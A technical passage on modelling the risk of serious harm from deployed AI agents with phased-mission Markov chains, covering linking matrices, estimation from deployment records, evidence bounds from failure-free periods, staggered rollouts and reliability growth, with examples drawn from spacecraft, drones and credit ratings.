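In the example so far, each phase starts with exactly the row that the last one left. In practice a company may review the system, move it to another host or revoke permissions between two phases. A linking matrix L represents this: L(i, j) is the probability that a system which ends one phase in state i starts the next in state j. The product for the year becomes

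p<sub>12</sub> = p<sub>0</sub>R<sup>2</sup>L<sub>1</sub>O<sup>6</sup>L<sub>2</sub>UL<sub>3</sub>T<sup>3</sup>.

If nothing happens at a boundary, L is the identity matrix, which leaves the row unchanged. If two phases use different sets of states, L has a row for each state in the earlier phase and a column for each state in the later one.

Suppose the company repairs every degraded system just before retirement. L<sub>3</sub> then sends both normal and degraded systems to the normal state, and the risk of harm over the year falls from 11.4% to 9.2%. The hazard in retirement starts at 0.50% but reaches 1.37% by the last month, because new faults accumulate.

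Over the three months of retirement, a system that starts degraded has a 22.3% chance of causing serious harm, compared with 2.9% for one that starts normal. Since 11.3% of deployments enter retirement degraded, repairing them all at that point lowers the total risk by 0.113 × (0.223 − 0.029), or about 2.2 percentage points. The reduction is proportional to the number of systems repaired, so a review that caught only 60% of the faults would leave the total at 10.1%.

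Multiplying the phases' separate chances of success understates the risk in the example. If each phase starts from normal, those chances are 0.972, 0.981, 0.990 and 0.971, and their product implies only an 8.3% chance of harm. La Band (2005) explains in *Systems Reliability for Phased Missions* that the product treats the phases as independent and assumes that every component works at the start of each one. The calculation therefore assumes a perfect repair at every phase boundary.

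Boundaries between phases can also add risk. In *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Multiple Phased Systems using DEEM*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues calculate the reliability of a spacecraft with four processors on a mission of about ten years. The craft runs two processors while it hibernates but needs three for launch, a planetary flyby or scientific observations, so it has to start a spare. With slow repairs, the probability that the mission fails is 11.8% if a spare starts correctly with probability 0.9, and 3.7% if that probability is 0.99.

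A change of phase may itself turn a working system into a failed one. La Band works through an example by Clarotti and colleagues with three components, A, B and C. The first phase requires any one of them, the second requires A together with B or C, and the last requires all three. Seven combinations of working and failed components keep the system working in the first phase, but only three of these do so in the second. Reliability engineers call the faults behind such a change latent failures. Somani's example is landing gear that breaks while an aircraft is cruising. Ma and Trivedi (1999) show in *An algorithm for reliability analysis of phased-mission systems* that latent failures make the probability of failure jump when the requirements become stricter. La Band assigns this jump to the later phase.

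For an AI deployment, latent faults usually belong in the degraded column of the linking matrix. A missing approval check that does not matter in a trial on dummy accounts becomes a fault when the agent gets access to real ones, but no harm has happened yet. The harm column should contain a nonzero entry only if the changeover can cause harm, for example if staff might expose the company's bank details while moving the agent to a new host. The analyst should then list this harm separately, because it happens after the last month of one phase and before the first month of the next.

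### Tests that find some of the faults

Safety engineers already use linking matrices for equipment tested at fixed intervals. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, by Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), models equipment that stands idle until an emergency, which happens at most once a year. Such a sensor or valve may fail without anyone noticing. In their model, one phase is the interval between two tests. When it ends, a linking matrix L moves each failure that the test can find into a repair state, and the phase starts again. If M is the matrix for the whole interval, the row after k intervals and tests is p<sub>0</sub>(ML)<sup>k</sup>.

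One of their cases is a single device with 2.7 dangerous failures per million hours. It detects half of these itself, immediately. A test every six months finds 90% of the rest, and the remaining tenth stay hidden for the full eight years of the calculation. On average, the device is unable to act 0.74% of the time. Their approximate formula shows where this comes from:

- Failures that the test can find contribute about 0.27 points. They last three months on average before the test.
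- Failures that the test cannot find contribute about 0.47 points. They are only a ninth as frequent, but nothing removes them, so they build up over the eight years.

The same could happen with an AI system that its owner reviews every quarter. Faults the review can't find would eventually account for most of the risk, and reviewing more often would not help with them. A model with a single degraded state doesn't capture this, because its linking matrix gives every fault the same chance of repair at each review. The analyst would need separate states for faults the review can find and faults it can't.

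A more thorough review is not always worth its cost. Bondavalli and colleagues also model a primary unit and a backup over 100 missions, with a check on the backup after every second mission. Raising the check's chance of finding a failed backup from 60% to 99% lowers the probability of system failure from 8.8% to 5.4%. But they assume that the cost of a check rises steeply with its thoroughness, and the cheapest policy they found uses a check that finds 80% of failures, leaving a 6.7% chance of system failure. The optimum depends on this cost curve, which an AI company would have to replace with its own.

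### Separate models or a single one

One way to organize the calculation is to build a separate model for each phase and join the models with linking matrices, as Bondavalli and colleagues do. Their software, DEEM, multiplies the final row of one phase by the linking matrix and uses the result to start the next. It works in continuous time, so a phase of length τ with a table of rates Q contributes the matrix exponential e<sup>Qτ</sup> instead of a power such as O<sup>6</sup>. Each model includes only the states that its phase needs, but engineers have to specify what happens to every state at every boundary, and a mistake there affects all later phases.

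Dugan's combined model needs no such mapping because all phases share one set of states. Somani objects that if a state counts as failure in any phase, the model counts it as failure for the whole mission, so the model is only suitable when the criteria for success stay the same. This limitation matters little for an AI deployment if the analyst defines serious harm as the same event throughout.

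Both methods assume constant failure rates within a phase and changes of phase at known times. Smotherman and Zemoudeh drop these assumptions. In their single non-homogeneous model, the row of probabilities follows the differential equation

dp/dt = pA(t),

where the table of rates A(t) covers failures, repairs and changes of phase, and any of these can vary with the date. La Band explains how the model treats a change at a fixed time. It does not appear in A(t) at all. The solver stops at that moment, transfers the probability from the old phase's states to the new phase's, and continues, which is what a linking matrix does. Smotherman and Zemoudeh found that solving the equation numerically could be several times faster than simulating many missions.

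In their model, A(t) can directly include a hazard that rises during the operation phase without an accumulation of faults, as happens when attackers gradually learn how to exploit a new agent. A monthly chain can do the same by using a different matrix each month. The single model also lets the speed of a phase change depend on the state of the system. *Phased mission effectiveness using a nonhomogeneous Markov reward model* (Smotherman and Geist, 1990) developed the model further. In its example, which La Band describes, operators start up a system, load it and then keep it on duty until 100 hours have passed. Loading takes longer when fewer components work.

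Smotherman and Geist also attach a reward or cost to each state and add it up over time. In the twelve-month example, counting one for each month that ends in the degraded state and zero for every other month gives an expected total of 0.99. An average deployment spends about one month of the year with a fault present, and a company could use this figure to plan its repair staff. However, the single model is large because every phase needs its own copy of the states, and the solver must take very short time steps when a rate changes abruptly.

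### Phases of uncertain length

A company rarely knows in advance how many months a phase will last. If the length K is random but does not depend on the state of the system, the analyst can replace the power of the phase's matrix M with its average:

M̄ = Σ<sub>k</sub> Pr(K = k) M<sup>k</sup>.

This is the discrete form of a method that La Band credits to Alam and Al-Saggaf, who start each phase with the expected row at the random time of the change. If several phases have independent random lengths, their averaged matrices can replace the powers in the product. With a fixed closing date, the lengths are not independent, because a longer release means a shorter operation phase. The analyst then has to calculate the product for each combination of lengths and average the results.

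The length of retirement has a large effect in the example. The total probability of harm is 8.1% if retirement lasts one month, 11.4% if it lasts three and 16.5% if it lasts six. Uncertainty about the length has much less effect if the average stays the same. With an equal chance of two months or four, the total is still 11.4%, because the hazard is almost constant during retirement, so each extra month adds nearly the same amount.

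Total harm changes much more if the length of retirement depends on the system's state. Suppose that after each month of retirement, a normal system has a 50% chance of finishing, but a degraded one has only a 20% chance because staff have to deal with the fault first. The average retirement then lasts about 2.2 months, and total harm is 11.5%. If every surviving system had a 45% chance of finishing, the average length would be about the same, but total harm would be only 10.1%. A company that records only the average length of its retirements would miss the extra harm caused by degraded systems staying in service longer.

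Drones provide a case with all three kinds of length. Steurer, Morozov and colleagues, in *Model-Based Dependability Assessment of Phased-Mission Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, model a delivery flight:

- Takeoff and landing each last exactly 60 time steps.
- The flight to the landing area continues with probability 0.99 at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average while the satellite navigation works.
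- The search for a landing spot ends with probability 0.01 per step if the navigation works and 0.001 if it has failed. A failure therefore stretches the average search from 100 steps to 1,000.

If the navigation fails before the search begins, the drone skips the search and lands at once. The model gives this a probability of 0.00041, below the designers' limit of 0.001. The load on the components also differs between phases, so their failure rates are three times as high in takeoff and landing as in the flight between them.

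The spacecraft of Bondavalli and colleagues can skip a phase too. According to La Band's account of the mission, if any processor is faulty at the end of the second hibernation, the craft skips a secondary set of observations to protect the main ones. It hibernates for the 240 hours those observations would have taken, so the mission ends on the same date by either route. The linking matrix sends some states to one phase and the rest to another, and the analyst adds up the harm along both routes. An AI company could represent a conditional update in the same way, with systems that pass a test moving to the new version and the others returning to operation on the old one.

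The drone's flight phase has no maximum length, which makes it a poor model of most updates. In *Towards the quantitative evaluation of phased maintenance procedures using non-Markovian regenerative analysis*, Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues apply phased-mission methods to maintenance that includes software upgrades, tests and configuration changes, and allow firm limits on how long each action takes. Their method requires more than an ordinary Markov chain, because the chance that an action ends soon depends on how long it has already taken. In a monthly model, a weighted average of powers of the transition matrix is enough to represent an update that takes between one and three months, if its length does not depend on the system's condition.

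### How the number of states grows

The twelve-month example is small because it lumps all faults together. If an analyst tracks n components separately and each either works or has failed, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, as Ma and Trivedi point out. An agent with ten tools would have 1,024 states, and a full transition matrix would have more than a million entries for each phase.

Solving the phases separately greatly reduces the number of states that must be solved at once. Bondavalli and colleagues' spacecraft model has 35 states in total, but DEEM solves at most 5 at a time. For a nuclear plant's reactor protection system, the whole model has about a million states and the largest part has 4,096. The calculation took at most a few tens of minutes on a Pentium III computer with 128 megabytes of memory.

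La Band saves memory in another way, by storing only the possible transitions. In an example with three components, only 12 of the 64 entries in the table of rates are nonzero, because two components practically never fail at the same instant. Over a month, however, several can fail and others can be repaired, so a matrix of monthly probabilities has far fewer zeros. An analyst with many components should therefore store the rates, or the probabilities for short steps, and calculate the monthly figures from those.

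A multi-phase Markov model can become too laborious for people to build long before it becomes too large for a computer to solve. Brissaud and Oliveira did not build one for two of their six cases, in which two of three devices must work, because each diagram would have needed 35 states. They conclude that multi-phase Markov models have "no real advantage" over the alternatives and probably the worst cost-benefit ratio. In the other four cases, fault trees, which combine the possible causes of a failure with "and" and "or", gave answers within 3.5% of the Markov model's and were easier for engineers to read.

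That conclusion applies to equipment whose parts fail independently and are tested on a regular schedule. Brissaud and Oliveira themselves note that fault trees cannot represent sequences of events. In the twelve-month example, the result depends heavily on the sequence, because a fault from the update does most of its damage if retirement comes next. The Markov model only has to track two conditions and harm, so a spreadsheet can handle it. For a system with dozens of separate components, the analyst could use fault trees to calculate the chance of harm within each phase, and keep the chain for the few conditions that carry over between phases.

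## Estimating the transition probabilities

The twelve-month example used invented probabilities. With real records, an analyst estimates them by counting. Let n<sub>i</sub>(t) be the number of deployments in state i just before step t, and n<sub>ij</sub>(t) the number of those that are in state j just after it. The estimate is

p̂<sub>ij</sub>(t) = n<sub>ij</sub>(t) / n<sub>i</sub>(t).

*Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) derives estimates of this kind for chains that an analyst can observe repeatedly. They are maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed moves most probable. *Discrete-time, discrete-state multistate Markov models from the perspective of algebraic statistics* (Gasbarra, Kubjas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the counting formula still gives these estimates when each step has its own transition probabilities.

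Suppose 200 companies run the same invoice agent, and at the start of March 180 of the agents are normal and 20 are degraded. During March, 9 of the normal ones become degraded and none causes harm. Staff repair 12 of the degraded ones, 7 stay degraded and one causes serious harm. The estimated row for normal is (0.95, 0.05, 0) and the row for degraded is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05).

Data from a single deployment can't supply these probabilities. If the deployment is normal at the start and end of March, the formula gives a probability of 1 for staying normal and 0 for the other two moves. It gives 0/0 for the degraded row, because the deployment didn't start the month degraded. The deployment's move in April can only be used to estimate April's matrix.

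### What pooling assumes

To get more observations, the analyst can pool deployments, as in the example. This assumes that all of them have the same matrix in the same month and that a move by one does not affect the others. The first assumption may fail if customers connect different tools or grant different permissions. The same problem arises in lending. Botha, Verster and Breedt (2025), in *Modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9*, review several credit studies in which borrowers with the same rating moved between states at different speeds. One remedy, the mover-stayer model, assumes that some borrowers never leave their state and that the rest follow an ordinary chain. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) examines the general problem, in which each observed path may follow a matrix somewhat different from the one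 the analyst wants to estimate.

The analyst can also pool steps within a phase, dividing the number of moves from i to j by the number of times a deployment was in state i during that phase. This assumes that the matrix is constant within the phase. One deployment could then supply an estimate, given enough steps, but it would be weak evidence that the phases are real. *Approximating a sequence of observations by a simple process* proves that any sufficiently long sequence of states can be approximated by a chain whose matrix is constant within each stretch, with no more stretches than there are states. With three states, a chain with at most three phases can therefore approximate any such sequence, whatever produced it.

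The choice of pooling determines how many probabilities the analyst has to estimate. Kiefer and Larson (2004), in *Testing Simple Markov Structures for Credit Rating Transitions*, count (K − 1)<sup>2</sup> for a matrix with K states, one of them absorbing. The absorbing row is known, and each of the other rows has to add up to 1. For the three-state chain:

| Assumption | Matrices | Probabilities to estimate |
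| --- | --- | --- |
| One matrix for the whole year | 1 | 4 |
| One matrix for each of four phases | 4 | 16 |
| One matrix for each of twelve months | 12 | 48 |

If completed retirement is a fourth state, these totals rise to 6, 24 and 72.

Even 48 probabilities can be hard to estimate, because the observations are unevenly spread. With 100 deployments in the twelve-month example, about 91 would enter the update month normal and only four degraded. The whole degraded row for that month would have to be estimated from those four. The true probability that a degraded system causes harm in that month is 0.08, so there is a 72% chance that none of the four does, and the estimate would then be zero.

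With more data, a regression can replace the separate matrices. Botha and colleagues had roughly 190 months of mortgage records and made the transition probabilities depend on inputs such as the central bank's interest rate and how far behind each borrower was on payments. Their regression models predicted better than a chain with one fixed matrix. An AI company could relate the chance of a fault to the number of tools connected, if it had recorded enough faults to fit the regression.

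### Testing whether the matrix is constant

Anderson and Goodman also gave a test of whether the transition probabilities are constant. The analyst fits the records twice, once with a single matrix for all T periods and once with a separate matrix for each. Separate matrices always fit at least as well, so the test depends on how much better they fit:

Λ = 2 Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i,j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub>(t) ln[p̂<sub>ij</sub>(t) / p̂<sub>ij</sub>],

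where p̂<sub>ij</sub> is the estimate from all periods together. If the matrix really is constant and the sample is large, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (T − 1)(K − 1)<sup>2</sup> degrees of freedom, the number of extra probabilities in the larger model. Comparing four phases of the three-state chain gives 12 degrees of freedom, and the analyst rejects constancy at the 5% level if Λ exceeds 21.0.

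A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 500 normal deployments go through an ordinary month and 10 become degraded, and in the update month 30 out of 500 do. The separate estimates are 2% and 6%, and the pooled one is 4%. Then

Λ = 2 [10 ln(0.02/0.04) + 490 ln(0.98/0.96) + 30 ln(0.06/0.04) + 470 ln(0.94/0.96)] ≈ 10.9.

Λ exceeds 3.84, the threshold for one extra probability, so the analyst rejects a constant matrix. With only 50 deployments in each month, and one fault in the first month and three in the second, the fault percentages would be the same but Λ would be 1.09, so the analyst would not reject a constant matrix.

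Credit analysts have tested whether transition probabilities stay constant on much larger records. Kiefer and Larson used Standard & Poor's ratings of US municipal bonds from 1986 to 2000, published as tables of rating moves over each period from one to fifteen years. If a constant yearly matrix P applies, the two-year table should match P<sup>2</sup>, the three-year table P<sup>3</sup>, and so on. The tables for one to four years were consistent with this (p = 0.33). Adding the five-year table made the fit doubtful (p = 0.02), and adding the six-year table made it untenable (p = 0.0000002). Kiefer and Larson advise re-estimating the matrix every few years.

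They could not reject a constant matrix for government debt, where the p-values were 1.0000. However, each sample had well under 100 borrowers, and they concluded that there was very little information about such rare moves. An AI company with a few dozen deployments would have the same problem, so passing the test would give it little reason to assume that updates don't matter.

The matrix may also change because the people who assign the states change their criteria. Lencastre, Raischel and colleagues (2014), in *Are credit ratings time-homogeneous and Markov?*, examined Moody's ratings of European banks from 2007 to 2012. A constant matrix fitted badly in early 2007, around mid-2009 and in late 2012. They suggest that new rating criteria may explain the break in 2007. Likewise, if an AI company starts counting more behaviours as faults, its records will show more moves into the degraded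 state even if the agent is the same.

Lencastre and colleagues checked the Markov property separately by comparing the observed matrix for a year with the product of the matrices for its two halves. The two should agree even if the halves differ, as long as the chain has no memory and the sample is large enough. In late 2012 the result was within its usual range, so a change of matrix could explain the poor fit. In 2007 and 2009 both checks failed, so giving each year its own matrix would not have been enough.

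### Fitting a chain to an agent's logs

Records are much easier to collect for the lower-level chain, in which each step is one action by the agent, because an agent may produce thousands of steps a day. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain, a method for fitting absorbing chains to such records, in April 2026.

1. **Clustering.** The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. It then groups similar steps by Ward's method, which starts with every step on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. It chooses the number of groups, m, with a score that is high when steps are close to their own group and far from the others. The groups, such as "plan" or "retry", become the states.
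2. **Smoothed counts.** If the logs show c<sub>i</sub> moves out of state i, and c<sub>ij</sub> of these go to j, the estimate is (c<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (c<sub>i</sub> + m + 2). Adding one to every count keeps a move that never occurred from getting a probability of zero. A run that stops before reaching success or failure contributes only the moves it made.
3. **Order test.** The program also fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. This always fits at least as well but has more probabilities, so the program compares the two by the Akaike information criterion, which charges a penalty for each one. It keeps the first-order chain only if that has the better score.
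4. **First-passage test.** The chain implies a distribution for the number of steps to success. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares it with the successful runs in the logs, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The chain passes if p is above 0.05.
5. **Intervals.** One set of 95% intervals comes from treating the added ones as a Bayesian prior. Another comes from the bootstrap, in which the program draws whole runs at random with replacement, estimates the chain again and repeats this many times.

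The method accepts a chain only if it passes both the first-passage test and the order test, which compares it with a second-order chain. In simulations, the order test was needed to detect two-step memory. It rejected all 15 sets of runs from a process with such memory, while the first-passage test rejected none. The combined rule accepted all 30 sets from a true first-order chain.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested whole fitted chains on held-out runs. For each of seven agent frameworks, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, it generated 400 synthetic runs, fitted a chain to half and compared the chain's predictions with the other half. Up to 50 steps, the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded never differed by more than 0.053. The paper used synthetic runs because the public data on these frameworks lacked the step-by-step features the method needs. Since those runs came from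 a true absorbing chain with some noise added, the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not that real agents behave like one.

The intervals were still wide, with a median width of about 0.11 for the transition probabilities. In one illustrative chain for ReAct, the chance of succeeding straight after a retry was 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

If a chain fails either test, the analyst can follow the paper's advice and divide the logs, or try better features or a richer model. For an updated agent, the natural dividing point is the date of the update in the change log. Mixing two versions can make the agent appear to have memory, because its earlier steps help indicate which version is running. Dividing the logs removes that effect but leaves less data for each version. Splitting them equally among three versions makes the intervals about 1.7 times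 as wide.

Neither the smoothing nor the tests work very well for serious harm. With five states, a state that the agent has left 50 times without ever failing gets a failure probability of 1/57, or 1.8%, only because the smoothing adds one to each count. Lowering that estimate to one in a million would take about a million logged moves out of the state, none of them failures. The first-passage test uses only successful runs, so an update that made rare failures more common might barely change its result.

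### How many failure-free weeks

Suppose a company wants to show that an agent's weekly hazard is below 0.5%. If the hazard is h each week, the probability of n weeks without harm is (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. To have 95% confidence, the company needs so many clean weeks that a hazard of 0.5% would produce them at most 5% of the time:

0.995<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

For a single deployment, 598 weeks is eleven and a half years. *CORE-RL* (2026) rearranges the same formula to give an upper bound of 1 − δ<sup>1/N</sup> on the failure rate after N trials without a failure, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If one failure occurred, the company would need 947 weeks instead of 598, by the corresponding formula for one failure.

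If the provider updates the agent every four weeks, each version gives only four weeks of evidence per deployment. The company would therefore need about 150 deployments, all free of harm for the full four weeks, unless it can justify counting evidence from earlier versions.

Those deployments have to be comparable and independent. If 150 customers use the same weights on the same servers, one bad change can affect them all at once. If they always fail together, they provide no more evidence than one deployment watched for four weeks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, questioned the assumption of independence even for programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a check for independence between repeated runs of an agent. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9 and runs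 are independent, two runs should both succeed 81% of the time. A figure well above that means the runs share some condition, such as an easy task.

Even if the deployments are independent, 598 clean weeks only bound the average hazard over those weeks. If the hazard were 1.9% in the first week after the update and zero in the next three, all 150 deployments would still be unharmed 5.6% of the time, so the data could not rule out this pattern at the 95% level. If the company applied the average bound to every week, it would then underestimate the hazard in the first week.

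A target of 0.5% a week is not demanding either, since it amounts to a 23% chance of serious harm in a year. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% would take about 15,500 clean weeks, or 3,875 deployments over a four-week version. Kalra and Paddock similarly calculated in *Driving to Safety* that showing self-driving cars are reliable in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list defends such calculations as a best case, in which nothing about the vehicle or the roads changes, so a claim that fails even then is certainly too optimistic. The contributor adds that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because developers take many precautions before a vehicle goes on the road.

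A clean record over fewer weeks does little to distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possible harm rates, 0.001 and 0.0005 per prompt. A run of 520 prompts with no harm is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a 44% chance. For the same number of prompts, this ratio gets closer to 1 as the harm gets rarer.

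This matters when an analyst compares phases. In the twelve-month example with 100 deployments, the update month has a hazard of 1.30% but still has a 29% chance of passing without any harm. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls such a gap an empty-tail artifact. On a graph it looks exactly like a real fall to zero, so the paper recommends checking the failure counts at the rarest rates instead of relying on the curve.

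### Updates that reach everyone on the same day

When a provider sends an update to all customers on June 1, its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes in the same deployments over the same period. For example, attackers may discover a new trick in June, or customers may give the agent more work at the end of a financial quarter. Adding more customers doesn't help, because they all received the update, so there is no record of June without it. If the chance of a fault in month t is a<sub>t</sub> before the update and a<sub>t</sub> + b after it, we can estimate a<sub>June</sub> + b from the June records, but not a<sub>June</sub> or b separately.

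Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists silent updates by the provider and changes in users' inputs as separate causes of drift in AI systems. To the customer, either can look like the model has become worse. Credit analysts have a similar difficulty because rating matrices vary with the business cycle, the borrower's industry and the time since a bond was issued, according to *Stability of ratings transitions*. If most of the recently rated firms in a sample come from a recession, an analyst may conclude that new ratings are fragile when the economy was the cause. *Non-Parametric Analysis of Rating Transition and Default Data* (2004) addresses this problem by estimating the effects of the economy and the rating's age together.

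A staggered rollout separates the two. Suppose the provider updates half the deployments on June 1 and the other half on July 1, and the monthly chance that a normal deployment becomes degraded is as follows.

| Group | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated on June 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Updated on July 1 | 1% | 2% |

In the second group, conditions in June added one percentage point without any update, so the update itself added one point. If everyone had received it on June 1, the provider would have seen a rise from 1% to 3% and overestimated the update's effect by a factor of two.

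The provider should choose the groups at random, because customers who volunteer for early access may be the ones who give the agent the hardest tasks. Each group also needs about 3,800 normal deployments for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3% at the 5% significance level. A popular product may have enough deployments to do this for faults, but serious harms are so much rarer that even a large staggered rollout would usually provide no direct evidence about them.

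Using several rollout dates also lets the provider compare new installations with older ones under the same conditions. In July, for example, one group is in its second month on the new version and the other is in its first.

### Failures without a denominator

The counting estimator needs n<sub>i</sub>(t), the number of deployments that could have failed, as well as the number that did. Ten accidents give a weekly hazard of 1% over 1,000 deployment-weeks, but only 0.01% over 100,000. Public records often contain only the accidents. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that companies keep most reliability data to themselves, and that a widely used public database of AI incidents draws mainly on news reports. They also observe that many AI failures have no natural unit of time. For example, people judge a chatbot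 by its share of wrong answers, and an analyst needs to know how many questions it gets each week to convert that share into a weekly hazard.

A published denominator may be the wrong one for estimating a transition probability. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI figure covers repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's figure counts tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and one for Google's Gemini counts a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts works. An analyst can't use these counts as numbers of independent trials. A 0% reported without a count might be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

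A company that keeps its own log can avoid most of this by recording, each week, how many deployments were in each state and which version each was running. It will still miss some failures. Bajaj classified 36 AI incidents from public sources and found that 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. The true share may be higher, because the sample excludes failures that nobody noticed.

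If a company learns of only half its serious harms, 598 weeks without a report show that the hazard is below 1%. The company would need 1,197 such weeks to support the original claim that it is below 0.5%. The share of harms it learns of may also change between phases. Staff often watch a new version closely, and this extra attention can raise the number of faults recorded after an update.

Suspensions bias the counts as well. Kiefer and Larson could safely treat withdrawn ratings of short-term company debt as missing data, because withdrawal usually meant only that the company had not renewed the loan. But staff often suspend an agent because they fear an accident. If the analyst drops suspended agents from the counts, the most dangerous ones disappear just before they would have caused harm, and the estimated hazard is too low for an agent that nobody is watching.

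The same problem arises in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), which considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed, so engineers have to reconstruct the outcome from the recorded data. The paper focuses mainly on logs that record a failure without its type. In its example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed dangers, but a coarse log would show only four failures. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor specifies only part of their prior belief and reports the worst conclusion consistent with it. They found that coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

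### Expert judgment and ranges

For very rare transitions, the analyst has to rely on judgment, as Brito and Griffiths did for underwater vehicles. It helps to express that judgment as imaginary observations. Suppose an engineer estimates the weekly hazard at 1% and gives this opinion the same weight as 100 weeks of records, with one harm in that time. After 150 real weeks without harm, the combined estimate is 1/250, or 0.4%. If the opinion instead has the weight of 1,000 weeks, with 10 harms, the estimate is 10/1,150, or 0.87%. Readers can then see how much the engineer's opinion affects the estimate, and can change its weight.

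Using a single estimate for each probability makes the final risk look more precise than it is. Kiefer and Larson illustrate this with a true probability of 0.0002. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of the estimate is 0.00045, more than twice the probability. With 5,000 observations, the standard error still equals the probability.

In the twelve-month example with 100 deployments, the three months of retirement would include about 37 deployment-months that start in the degraded state. If four of these end in serious harm, the estimated monthly probability of moving from degraded to serious harm is 11%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 25%. Moving this probability from the bottom of the interval to the top, with everything else in the chain unchanged, raises the risk for the whole year from 8.9% to 15.8%, so uncertainty about one entry out of sixteen can nearly double the result.

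Setting all sixteen to their worst values at once would exaggerate the uncertainty, because they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. To avoid this with the bootstrap, the analyst draws 100 deployments at random, with replacement, from the 100 on record, re-estimates all the matrices, recalculates the year's risk, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report. This range reflects only chance variation between deployments, so it would not correct for a flaw in the records, such as half the harms going unreported.

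The bootstrap also fails when the records contain no serious harm, because every new sample will contain none either and the range will be zero to zero. The analyst should then use the bound for failure-free trials. If none of the 37 degraded months had ended in serious harm, the monthly probability could still be as high as 7.8%, and the analyst should run the chain with values from zero to 7.8%.

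## Hazard at the start and the end of service

In the twelve-month example, which uses invented probabilities, release and retirement account for two-thirds of the harm. Records from real systems often show more failures soon after release than later, but this is not always because the systems improve. There is much less evidence about retirement.

### How fast a team finds faults

Reliability growth is a fall in failure rate as a team finds and fixes faults. In the Goel–Okumoto model, a program starts with a limited stock of faults, and the team finds them at a rate proportional to the number left. Let a be the expected total, b the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light, and m(t) the expected number found by time t. Then

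dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e<sup>−bt</sup>).

Suppose an agent has 40 faults at release and b is 0.1 per week. The company finds about 25 of them in the first ten weeks, 9 in the next ten and 3 in the ten after that. Each discovery is also a failure, so failures fall from 4 a week at release to 0.54 a week after twenty weeks. If one failure in a thousand causes serious harm, the weekly hazard falls from 0.4% to about 0.05%. The analyst can enter each week's figure in that week's transition matrix.

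It is hard to estimate a from the early part of the curve. After five weeks, the company in this example has found about 16 faults. An agent with 71 faults and a b of 0.05 would have produced almost the same record, with about 16 faults found after five weeks and 8.3 instead of 8.8 at the halfway point. But it would have 55 faults left, compared with 24 for the company's agent.

The Goel–Okumoto model also assumes that the team repairs each fault immediately and without mistakes. Gokhale, Philip and colleagues drop both assumptions in *A Non-Homogeneous Markov Software Reliability Model with Imperfect Repair*. Each state of their chain is a pair (i, j), where i is the number of faults fixed and j is the number waiting for repair. New faults join the queue at a time-varying rate λ(t), and the team repairs them one at a time at a constant rate μ. Gokhale and colleagues solve the chain by holding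 λ(t) constant over short intervals, as in the railway models.

In their calculations, repair time made little difference as long as the team could fix faults faster than testers found them. The agent above would not meet that condition at first if its team could fix only two faults a week. Ignoring chance variation, the backlog would grow to about six faults after seven weeks and clear only after sixteen. If the agent is already in service, these known faults can still cause harm until they are fixed.

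Imperfect repair made a larger difference in their examples and delayed the software's release date. If 80% of repairs succeed, 15% replace the old fault with a new one and 5% replace it with two, then 100 repairs reduce the number of faults by only 75. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised policies and tighter controls on an agent's actions as repairs, and any of these can affect behaviour unrelated to the fault.

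Gokhale and colleagues take λ(t) from a model in which discovery depends on test coverage:

m(t) = aKc(t),

where c(t) is the share of possible fault sites that the tests have exercised, and K is the chance that a test detects a fault at a site it exercises. With 40 faults and K at 0.9, even complete coverage leaves four undiscovered. They then carry the remaining faults into service and use new values of K and c there, because customers use software differently from testers. For an ordinary program, the possible fault sites can be parts of the code. It is hard to draw up a similar list for an agent that accepts any request in English. If discovery slows, the faults may be running out, or the testers may just have stopped thinking of new kinds of request.

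### A falling hazard with no improvement

The observed hazard can fall even if nobody fixes anything. Suppose 90% of deployments have a constant monthly hazard of 0.1%, and the other 10% are badly set up and have a constant monthly hazard of 5%.

| Month | Badly set-up share of deployments still unharmed | Average hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.59% |
| 13 | 5.7% | 0.38% |
| 25 | 3.2% | 0.26% |
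| 37 | 1.8% | 0.19% |

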